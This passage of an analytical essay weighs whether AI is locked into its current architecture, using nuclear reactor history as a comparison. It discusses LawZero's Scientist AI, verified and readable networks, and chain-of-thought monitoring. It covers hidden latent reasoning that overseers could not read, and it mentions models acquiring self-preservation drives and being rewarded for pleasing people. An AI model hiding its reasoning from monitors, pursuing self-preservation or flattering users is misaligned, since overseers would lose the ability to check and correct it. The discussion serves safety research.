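The type of layer is only weakly entrenched. In October 2025, Fichtl and colleagues checked a popular ranking based on users' votes and knew of no model in the top ten that used anything other than full attention. By May 2026, models that combined full attention with selective forms that need less computation had reached the top five for web development and the top 20 for text. Other developers replaced most of their attention layers with ones that carry forward a fixed-size summary. The Qwen team first offered such a hybrid as an alternative to its usual models, then adopted it for its main series in February 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), has 69 layers of the summary type. Its other 24 layers use selective attention, as Raschka notes in a summary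 linked from *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, so none uses full attention. Developers made these changes within about a year, while keeping the rest of the block, the training method and the chips.

The model type seems more firmly fixed, though there is less evidence for this. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* observes that the largest and most capable open models still write one token at a time, and lists text diffusion among the alternatives. A company that switched to diffusion could keep its data centres, training data and even its attention layers. It would have to rebuild much of the software that runs finished models, because that software relies on storing data about earlier tokens and adding to it as the model writes. Those costs are modest for a large company, so the scarcity of big diffusion models may have more to do with doubts about their quality. Some developers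 are loosening the one-token rule without abandoning it. StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, for example, predicts three extra tokens at each step.

Training by gradient descent is strongly entrenched. The libraries, the chips and nearly all of the field's practical knowledge are built around it. But it also has a large advantage on merit, because backpropagation calculates how to adjust billions of weights at once, whereas a random change, as in evolutionary search, has to be tested to see whether it helps. In the 1980s backpropagation beat a rival method, the Boltzmann machine, that was closer to how the brain learns but much less efficient. Evolutionary search is now used for a different task. Fichtl and colleagues describe a system called STAR that uses it to choose how to arrange a model's layers, and the company Liquid AI used STAR to develop a small model for phones and laptops. Gradient descent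 still sets the weights in such models.

The approach of scaling learned systems is the most entrenched of all, because hundreds of billions of dollars a year depend on it. But AI researchers have abandoned a dominant approach before. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most of them worked on programs that followed written rules, and AI students had to master LISP or Prolog until well into the 1990s. The rule-based approach had its own languages, machines and experts, but far less money behind it than scaling has now, and its successor needed decades and a lucky supply of cheap chips to replace it.

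Scaling has also stayed dominant because it has worked. In 2020 Hooker doubted that ever-larger networks would remain worth the cost, pointing to an image-recognition model that had nearly doubled in size to gain just over one percentage point in accuracy. Developers went on to build far larger models, which proved far more capable. A slowdown in that progress would be a harder test of lock-in. Companies free to choose would move money into other approaches, while those with bonds to repay and data centres to fill would have a strong reason to keep scaling.

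## Whether a safer AI architecture is being passed over

Lock-in to one AI architecture does harm only if it keeps out a better one. The argument's fifth premise is that a safer architecture exists, or that researchers could develop one. Several groups are working on candidates, including the Montreal non-profit LawZero (2026), which announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to its work.

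### What "safer" could mean

A reactor is safer if it is less likely to release radioactive material, or would release less of it. AI researchers have no single equivalent definition. Some want to be able to prove that a system's behaviour will stay within stated limits. Others want internals that people can read, so that an inspector can see why a system did something. Still others want a system with no goals of its own, which would have no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off.

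Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into affordances (roughly, what a system can do in the world), goal-directedness and intelligence, and treat each as a matter of degree. They want to limit affordances and goal-directedness while increasing intelligence. A chess program shows why the combination matters, because it pursues victory relentlessly but can only move pieces.

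To test whether one of these properties belongs to the architecture, one can keep the network the same, change its training or its use, and see whether the property survives. Much of the behaviour that worries researchers today would fail this test. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, trace it to two stages of training. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn high scores. If people give the scores, this rewards a model for pleasing them. Both stages would work much the same with state-space layers as with attention.

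### Guaranteed safe AI

The most complete plan for provable safety is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

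In a simple invented example, an AI controls the valves of a water tank that holds 100 litres. In the world model, at most 5 litres per second flow in, and an open drain removes 6. The specification is that the tank never overflows. A safety program checks the level every second and opens the drain whenever there are more than 90 litres, whatever the AI proposes. If the level is 90 or less, it can't exceed 95 a second later. If it is above 90, the drain is open and the level falls by at least 1 litre in the next second. A tank that starts at 95 litres or less therefore never goes above 95.

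This proof would cover a transformer as well as any other design, because it doesn't depend on how the AI works. It does depend on the world model. If a burst pipe lets in 8 litres a second, the tank gains 2 litres a second even with the drain open and overflows, although the proof contains no mistake.

Tanks are easy to model, but most of what people want AI to do is not. An assistant that writes to thousands of people would need a world model that covers how those people react, and a specification that defines "do no harm" mathematically. Better automated provers would help with the verifier but would not supply the world model or the specification.

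So far, engineers have mostly verified small systems or proved narrow claims. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with 300 neurons. Each neuron in these networks is either on or off, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but their method ruled out most of these without checking them one by one. Later methods handle much larger networks, but usually to prove claims such as that a tiny change to an image won't change its label. None of these verified networks is a general-purpose assistant, so they offer little basis for comparison with a language model's abilities. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the wider plan with a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed.

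### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded LawZero in 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. Its core is a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 5%. A language model instead calculates the probability of which words come next, so it can give a false sentence a high probability if people often write it.

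LawZero wants to prevent this through a step called contextualization, which sorts the training data before the Predictor learns from it. Measurements, proofs and the results of running code go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that someone said something, with the source and date, and the Predictor has to estimate whether what they said is true.

Suppose, as another invented example, that 20% of food supplements work. Sellers claim that their supplement works in 90% of the cases where it does and 80% of the cases where it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a seller's claim raises the probability that a supplement works only from 20% to 22%. Suppose the supplement then passes a clinical trial that 80% of working supplements and 10% of useless ones pass. The probability rises to 69%. A model that had learned only to imitate advertisements would produce the claim that the supplement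 works.

For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes statements that bear on the answer, such as the outline of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true and averages over the possibilities. If it assigns a 40% probability to a proof outline being sound, and assigns the theorem a 95% probability if the outline is sound and 30% if it isn't, its answer is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 30% = 56%. People can read these intermediate statements, and training penalizes inconsistent probabilities.

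LawZero would also train the Predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, never on what happens after someone uses its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. It is meant to remove any incentive for the Predictor to make its own forecasts come true, as a footballer could by forecasting a defeat and then playing badly. It rules out reinforcement learning that rewards effects on the world. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks.

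The software around the Predictor uses such forecasts as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it asks for the probability of harm if it releases the answer, *p*₁, and if it stays silent, *p*₀. It withholds the answer if the increase in the log-odds of harm reaches a threshold *α*:

ln[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] ≥ *α*

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm were otherwise 1%, the left side would be about 3.7, and the software would return no prediction.

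Small risks could still add up. If 1,000 released answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the increases added together, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem and leave it to the designers of each deployment to show that the total stays within a limit.

### The theorem and what it assumes

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even behind the guardrail:

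*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R*, they group the Predictors that random initialization could produce according to how badly each fits the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either number in practice. They argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, and the guardrail wrongly approves every turn. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

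Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small because the illustration treats errors as independent, and errors in trained networks often share a cause. If one Predictor in 1,000 had a blind spot for slow psychological harm, that one flaw could cause all 10,000 errors, and the share would be 10⁻³. The argument for a small *C* is also informal. Training that ignores consequences doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors, but it could favour them by accident.

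The theorem also doesn't cover harm from deliberate misuse, interactions among several Predictors, or mistakes caused by too little data. It measures danger by what the data imply rather than by what is true, so the guardrail could pass a hazard that the data don't reveal, a problem similar to that of the burst pipe.

It also does not cover agents that people build on top of the Predictor. A company could ask the Predictor which of 20 sales emails is most likely to produce a sale, send that one, and repeat. The whole system would then have a goal, even though the Predictor would not. LawZero would put any such goals in ordinary code that people can audit, which is an improvement on goals hidden in a network's weights. But whether a system has goals would still depend partly on how people use the Predictor.

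Scientist AI mostly changes the data, the training objective and the software around the model. Its Predictor is a neural network trained with gradients, and the proposal does not rule out a transformer.

### Where Scientist AI stands

Nobody has published a working Scientist AI. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed the requirements for contextualization, which the rest of the design depends on, but did not provide a finished algorithm. The one experiment on LawZero's research page used existing open language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal signals, often with perfect accuracy. Because the experiment did not test Scientist AI, it can't show how Scientist AI compares with ordinary language models in ability.

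Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its immediate aim is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, though it may later build a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats Scientist AI as a complement to independent checks and operational controls. For example, an AI agent might propose installing a software patch, and the guardrail would allow it only if the predicted risks were low enough.

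As an add-on, Scientist AI is more like the emergency pumps of a light-water plant than a different reactor. It would not have to displace the dominant design, so lock-in would be less of an obstacle, and every company running a language model would be a potential customer. However, a guardrail has to interpret what the other system is doing, and if language models keep improving, a much weaker Predictor may not detect a harmful plan. LawZero may therefore need to work at large scale even to build the add-on.

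The new public money is less than a thousandth of what the five largest technology companies spent on data centres in 2025. But it is a large commitment for a group of 40 people with no finished product, and it is hard to call the idea neglected.

### Models built to be readable

Anyone who has a copy of an ordinary network can see its weights, but it is hard to tell from billions of numbers how the network works. Some researchers study networks after they have been trained, while others build networks that are easier to interpret.

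One way is to force the network to work through concepts that people have named. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described "concept bottleneck" models, which might identify a bird by first estimating its wing colour and beak shape, then naming the species from those estimates alone. A person who notices that the model has misjudged the beak can correct that estimate, which changes the answer. On bird photographs and knee X-rays, such models were about as accurate as ordinary ones. People must choose and label the concepts, though, which is much harder for general conversation than for birds. A network can also encode extra information in the exact values of its estimates, so that a wing colour of 0.83 means something different from 0.84.

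In early 2026 the start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that passes its predictions through a large set of concepts. The company reported results comparable to those of ordinary open models of similar size. Steerling-8B is far larger than the early concept models but far smaller than the leading language models.

Another way is to remove most of the connections. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. They could then trace small circuits, such as one that determines whether a piece of code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. At a given size, removing more connections made a model easier to read but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off. But the team struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions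 of nonzero weights, whereas the largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion.

Readability depends more on the network's structure than the other kinds of safety do, so a readable network is the best candidate for a safer architecture in the strict sense. But Gao's readable networks are transformers, so even here a safer design need not mean abandoning the dominant one. Readable internals also improve safety only if somebody examines them, understands what they find and can act on it.

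### What today's models write down

Many language models now work through a hard problem in text before they answer. Developers call this text a chain of thought, and a person or another AI system can check it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls such monitoring a unique opportunity for AI safety, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. The paper urges developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. Bengio, the leading advocate of a different kind of AI, is a co-author, so he too sees something worth protecting in the present kind.

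Models reason in readable text partly because of their architecture. In a standard transformer, information moves up through the layers and can return to the bottom only as a written token. If a problem takes more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model has to work through it partly in text. That text may still be an incomplete or misleading account of how the model reached its answer, but the model can't easily solve hard problems without it.

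A different design could do more of its reasoning without writing it down. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues modified GPT-2 to feed its internal state back into the network instead of turning it into a word. This method did better than written reasoning on some logic puzzles but worse on school mathematics problems. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion weights that can run the same layers many times before it writes a token.

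Such designs are attractive because an internal state can carry far more information than a token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. An internal state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, holds 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. A network couldn't use all of that capacity, but even a small part of it could make reasoning faster or better, though people could not read that reasoning.

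So the next architecture could be less safe than the current one. Lock-in would then protect people while it lasted, because the software, skills and habits that favour writing one token at a time would also preserve the text that overseers read. Reactors that aren't light-water can similarly lack one of that design's safety features, as Chernobyl's reactors did.

However, keeping the architecture would not be enough to keep the benefit. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two rough indicators of how useful the written reasoning is to an overseer: how much a model can do without writing anything down, and how far it can control what its reasoning contains. Some architectural changes raised the first, but so did better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning and training on text from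 other models could raise the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. More broadly, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

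Readable reasoning therefore depends on architecture, training and scale together. A hidden-state design could remove it quickly, and continued progress with the present design may remove it more slowly. Developers have a reason to be careful about which rival architectures they fund, because a policy of supporting any alternative to the transformer would support designs with hidden reasoning as readily as designs with readable circuits.

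### Compared with the rival reactors of 1955

In 1955 light water's rivals were much more developed than most of these AI designs are now. Britain was building its gas-graphite station at Calder Hall. A small fast reactor in Idaho, cooled by a sodium-potassium alloy, had produced electricity in 1951. Canada had been running a heavy-water research reactor since 1947, and Oak Ridge had run a small molten-salt reactor for several days in November 1954 as part of a nuclear-powered aircraft project. Nobody had shown that any of these could produce cheap electricity safely for decades, but engineers could measure temperatures, find leaks and learn which parts failed.

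Readable networks come closest to that position, because researchers have trained them and measured their abilities and limits. Verified controllers also exist, but they are further from a general-purpose AI than the Oak Ridge reactor was from a power station. Scientist AI is at an earlier stage, with a detailed mathematical argument but no published prototype. In that respect it is closer to Philip Abelson's 1946 submarine proposal, which left out nearly everything about the reactor.

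That comparison is partly encouraging, because *Nautilus* put to sea less than nine years after Abelson's report, though with a different coolant. An idea can be immature because it is bad or because few people have worked on it, and an outsider can't easily tell which. For now, the strong version of the fifth premise has little support, since nobody can point to an AI design that is both clearly safer than today's leading models and about as capable. The weaker version, that researchers could develop one, is plausible, and work on readable networks gives it some experimental support.

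### What would show that a safer rival exists

The most convincing evidence would be a working system that outsiders can test. Its developers would need to train it and an ordinary model on similar data with similar computing power. They would then need to compare the models' abilities as well as their failures, because a model that is safe only because it can do very little would not count as a rival.

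They would also have to show that the design made the difference. To test contextualization, they could train two networks of the same type and size on the same documents, labelling the sources for only one. If the network trained with labels gave better-calibrated answers on contested claims and imitated fewer human drives, contextualization would be working as LawZero hopes. If a little further training on ordinary text erased the difference, the safety would depend on how people handled the model afterwards.

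Showing that failures are rare takes many tests. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and those tests are weak evidence about real use unless the system behaves the same way there. The result would also have to hold as the system grew, since Gao's team found readability hard to preserve in larger models.

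Bengio and colleagues propose testing their theorem by training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it. LawZero's demonstration, planned for 2027, could begin to supply such evidence if it includes a Predictor that other researchers can examine, along with its results on the tests that ordinary models take.

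## Where the comparison between reactors and AI breaks down

The sixth premise of the lock-in argument is that changing course is much cheaper early than late. This is plainly true of reactors, because a utility that regrets its choice after ten years owns an expensive plant with decades of life left. An AI company in the same position mostly owns software and chips that it was going to replace anyway. That makes a poor choice of AI design easier to undo, but other differences between the two technologies could make it harder.

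### Eighty-year reactors and six-year chips

AI chips have much shorter lives than reactors. Torness and Sizewell B each took eight years to build. The NRC licenses a new American reactor for 40 years and has allowed some to run for up to 80. Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of their servers over six years in their accounts, and in 2025 Amazon cut its figure for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

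Models change faster still. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, an updated version in October and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Developers often train an existing network further instead of starting again, so not every release is a chance to change the architecture.

Suppose the numbers of reactors and chips stay constant, the ages of each are evenly spread, and every order from today is for a different design. If the first unit of the new design arrives after *d* years and each unit lasts *L* years, the share of units replaced by the new design after ten years is (10 − *d*)/*L*, up to 100%.

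| Stock | Wait for first new unit | Service life | Share changed after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors with short lives | 8 years | 40 years | 5% |
| Reactors with long lives | 8 years | 80 years | 2.5% |
| Chips already on sale | 1 year | 6 years | 100% (complete after 7 years) |
| Chips that still have to be designed | 3 years | 6 years | 100% (complete after 9 years) |

Only about 10 to 21 of the world's 417 reactors would have changed, whereas a new AI architecture could take over the whole stock of AI hardware within the decade, even if it needed its own chips. Growth would speed up both changes, but AI computing is growing much faster than nuclear power.

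Short product lives weaken lock-in by giving buyers more chances to switch, but they don't remove buyers' reasons for choosing the same design again. A keyboard lasts only a few years, yet people have replaced QWERTY keyboards with more QWERTY keyboards for well over a century.

### What a trial costs

Trying out a new reactor takes years and a great deal of money, while a first trial of an AI design can cost less than a restaurant meal. NuScale had spent $1.8 billion on its small light-water design by 2023 without building a reactor.

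Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They combined one year's methods with another year's data to estimate how much methods and data had each contributed to progress. Their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. A modern GPU does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so one such run would take about seven hours and cost about $20 at a rental price of $3 an hour.

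However, results from small runs can be misleading, because many improvements do little for small models, or even harm them, and help only large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which splitting a network into experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher who saw only the small run might drop the idea. The larger run is 100,000 times the size of the smaller one, whereas the first commercial AGRs were about 19 times the size of their prototype.

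Developers can reduce this risk by scaling up in steps. If each run is ten times as large as the one before, the five runs from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ operations together use 11% as much computing as a single run of 10²⁵. Kairos is also scaling up its reactors in steps, but each step takes years, while a large AI company can finish most of these runs in days. An AI developer can therefore see how one trial turns out before paying for the next. American utilities did not do this with reactors in the 1960s.

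AI models are cheaper to test than reactors, which weakens lock-in, mainly for properties that a short test can measure. Developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once and collect more test results in a day than a reactor fleet produces in decades. But they learn only about the situations they thought to test, and tests on a small model may miss dangers that come from abilities only a larger one has.

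### Shared chips, easy copying and many developers

An AI company can test a rival design on the same GPUs that run its current models, whereas a utility can't test sodium cooling in a light-water plant. Several companies have already replaced most of the attention layers in their models without changing chips. Being able to reuse chips weakens lock-in, except for designs that GPUs run badly, such as capsule networks.

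A bigger difference is that AI models can be copied. Each new reactor has to be built from the ground up, and in the United States later ones often cost more than earlier ones. A trained model is a file, so once one developer has made a new design work and published it, others can use it within days. An abandoned AI design also leaves behind papers and code that a newcomer can pick up at little expense, whereas restarting molten-salt work after the AEC cut it off meant finding new staff, equipment and money.

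Yet copying also makes a bad model harder to withdraw than a reactor, which a regulator can order to shut down. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Sastry and colleagues note that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

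Hatz also lists the leading role of private companies as a main difference between the two fields. In the 1960s the AEC could end most American research on a reactor type by withdrawing its money, but no single agency or company can do that to an AI design. This also weakens lock-in, though less than one might expect from the number of developers, because only a few can afford to build the largest models and those few compete for similar customers and investors.

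### Better algorithms against more computing power

The need for enormous training runs is one of the main reasons to expect computing power to entrench today's designs, but new figures from Anthropic make this less convincing. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were ahead of every earlier model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, gives its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than additional computing has.

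According to a post in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there points out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more.

At the rental price above, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $200 million. That is about 2% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The richest developers could therefore afford to train a rival architecture at close to full size, so if they don't, the cost of the run is probably not the main reason.

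Algorithms can improve without new architectures. Patel and Han found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The figure for models includes changes to the training method as well as to the network. The training runs were tiny by industry standards, and if Davidson is right that the gains from many improvements grow with scale, changes to the model may matter more in large systems.

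Kaplan's figures suggest that reinforcement learning is another source of progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but scores 137, below o1 and o3.

Better data would probably help a rival architecture too, and reinforcement learning might as well, so the rival wouldn't have to reproduce all of the transformer's progress from scratch. But rapid improvement from data and training gives companies less reason to look for a new architecture.

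Computing power can still entrench a design by limiting which experiments researchers run. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to *L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45, where *L* is research labour and *K* is the computing power available for experiments. Ten times as much labour with the same computing power gives only about 3.5 times the progress. An unfamiliar design therefore has to compete for computing power with improvements that will probably produce results sooner. Molten salt had much the same difficulty competing with the breeder for the AEC's money.

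Kaplan's account therefore weakens the claim that computing power ties companies to the transformer. It does less to weaken the claim that they are tied to large-scale computing, because Anthropic's spending on it keeps rising even though most of its training runs are smaller than outsiders assumed.

### Rules that don't assume one design

AI has no licensing code that favours the transformer as the NRC's older rules favoured light water. Some AI laws may favour unusual designs, because they apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing (10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53). A new design that reached the same abilities with less computing would face lighter rules, whereas a new reactor design faced extra licensing work.

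That also means a capable model could escape scrutiny. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, raised this concern, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers.

Future rules could be less neutral between architectures. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Loss is easy to calculate for a model that predicts one token at a time. For a diffusion model, developers usually calculate only an upper bound on it, and the Predictor in LawZero's Scientist AI would train on a different objective. A limit based only on loss would therefore fit some designs much better than others. Tests of a finished model's abilities can apply to any design, and Kaplan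 would rather use those, along with tests of whether the model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Rapid progress, dependence and permanent harm

AI's rapid development helps developers replace a design, but it also makes the leading design harder to catch. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. If that pace continued, the length would double five times in 18 months, so a rival that took that long to match today's leader would then face one that could handle tasks 32 times as long. Light water's rivals had more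 time to catch up, because its construction costs rose for years.

Rapid progress in AI also shortens the period in which changing course is easy. The NRC did not offer a design-neutral alternative to its 1956 rules until 2026. If a government took even three years to set up a programme for rival AI designs, users might already have built a great deal around the current ones.

AI users may depend on AI in a way that electricity customers never depended on light-water reactors. A factory uses electricity the same way whichever kind of reactor produced it, but a company that uses AI agents writes instructions, tests and security checks to suit the way those agents behave. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes how software engineers increasingly write specifications and guidelines for agents, while the agents write and revise the code. Schieferdecker expects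 this to create new forms of path dependence as AI shapes more of software development.

Customers depend on a model's behaviour rather than on how its layers work. They already adjust to new versions every few months, and a developer could train a new architecture to imitate an older model, so their dependence makes lock-in to attention only slightly stronger. It is a larger obstacle to safer designs that behave differently. For example, a Predictor that returns probabilities could check a coding agent's work, but it couldn't simply replace the agent.

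Some harms from AI may also be impossible to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe people gradually losing influence over the economy, culture and politics as institutions come to rely on AI and stop serving people's interests. Changing course could then be impossible, not just expensive. Fukushima did lasting damage, but governments could still close reactors and change the rules afterwards.

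*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes this scenario for including feedback that worsens the problem but not the opposition that might stop it. Nuclear power supports this objection, since Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 after decades of public protest. But Germany could get electricity from other sources. If AI systems ran much of a country's administration, opponents might need those same systems to organize their replacement. This risk makes it more dangerous to wait for proof of a serious defect, though it doesn't make lock-in to a particular architecture more likely.

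### When AI does the research

AI models increasingly help design their successors, which no reactor of the 1960s could do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

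METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI assistance was speeding up Anthropic's progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli argues that AI's share of the speed-up falls below half after accounting for the extra computing power that Anthropic gave its researchers.

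AI research done by AI could offer a way out of lock-in. An established design is protected largely by the labour needed to switch to a rival. Somebody has to rewrite the software, tune the code and learn how the unfamiliar method behaves, and AI agents can do a growing share of this. In the earlier example, the next improvement to an established method costs 3.5 and the first improvement to its rival costs 10. If AI cut both costs by 90%, they would fall to 0.35 and 1. Improving the rival would still cost nearly three times as much, but a company could try it for less than a third of what a routine improvement to the established method used to cost.

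That example treats the whole cost as labour. If experiments still need scarce computing power, the saving is smaller. AI agents could then produce far more ideas than anyone can test, and a company under pressure would probably test the ones closest to what already works.

The opposite argument is that AI will make researchers follow the existing path faster. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, compares science to gradient descent. Scientists keep making the changes that most improve their current theories, until no small change helps, even though a very different theory might be better. Mabrok discusses AI both as a way to explore such alternatives and as a possible amplifier of lock-in. (Mabrok's claim that better theories almost certainly exist is open to the objection that Liebowitz and Margolis made about losing technologies, since nobody can inspect a theory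 that no one has developed.)

Some of this seems likely in AI for practical reasons. Models learn about AI research from a literature that is mostly about neural networks trained by gradient descent, so they are likely to suggest variations on them. Automated research also works best when a quick score shows whether a change helped. Loss and coding tests provide such a score, but researchers have no equally quick test for whether a system has dangerous goals. If agents judged designs by small runs, they would also tend to miss those that work well only at scale. Agents told only to improve performance might choose a design with hidden reasoning because it scored better.

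AI agents will probably weaken whatever lock-in remains around attention, because they could try hundreds of new layers and use short training runs to at least pick out the promising ones. They are less likely to lead companies away from the broader approach of scaling learned systems, since the agents are themselves a product of that approach and need large data centres to run. Whether they find a safer design depends largely on whether someone gives them a good measure of safety to aim for and enough computing power to pursue it when it conflicts with performance.

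### What nuclear analogies can establish

Hatz argues that comparing two technologies can be useful even when they are not much alike. Writers on AI have borrowed concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, and looked to nuclear history for mistakes to avoid. They have also cited bold proposals from the 1940s to show that governments once took such ideas seriously. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The plan failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Hatz also considers it useful to learn that a policy that worked for nuclear technology is unsuitable for AI.

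The history of light-water reactors can serve as a warning because it shows how a design developed for one customer can dominate a different market before anyone has properly compared the alternatives. It also suggests what to look for in AI, such as large orders placed before anyone has much experience with a design, or rules that assume one design. But it is no basis for estimating the probability that AI is locked in, or how much would be lost if it is.

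The comparison is limited partly because history offers no direct counterfactuals, a point Hatz cites from Toby Ord. We can't observe how reactors would have developed in the 1950s without a nuclear submarine programme. Hatz also cites a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe about drawing conclusions from a single case. Adding QWERTY and the British coal wagons gives more cases, but economists study these because the old technology lasted. People write much less about the many technologies that users dropped as soon as something better appeared, so a collection of famous cases makes lock-in look more common than it is.

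Most of the nuclear comparisons in Hatz's review also concern weapons, treaties or safety regulation, and none of its four subject areas is the choice between competing designs. The light-water case fills that gap, but it has been scrutinized less than the better-known comparisons with arms control. Hatz adds that AI is developing so quickly that the most relevant comparison may change before researchers finish studying it.

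## What the reactor case suggests for keeping alternatives open

Governments that want to keep rival AI designs alive face a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify the effort. Once the harms are plain, changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge thought mistakes were unavoidable, so he advised choosing technologies in which they are quick to find and cheap to correct. Genus and Stirling complained in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that other scholars often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the advice.

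### Four warning signs

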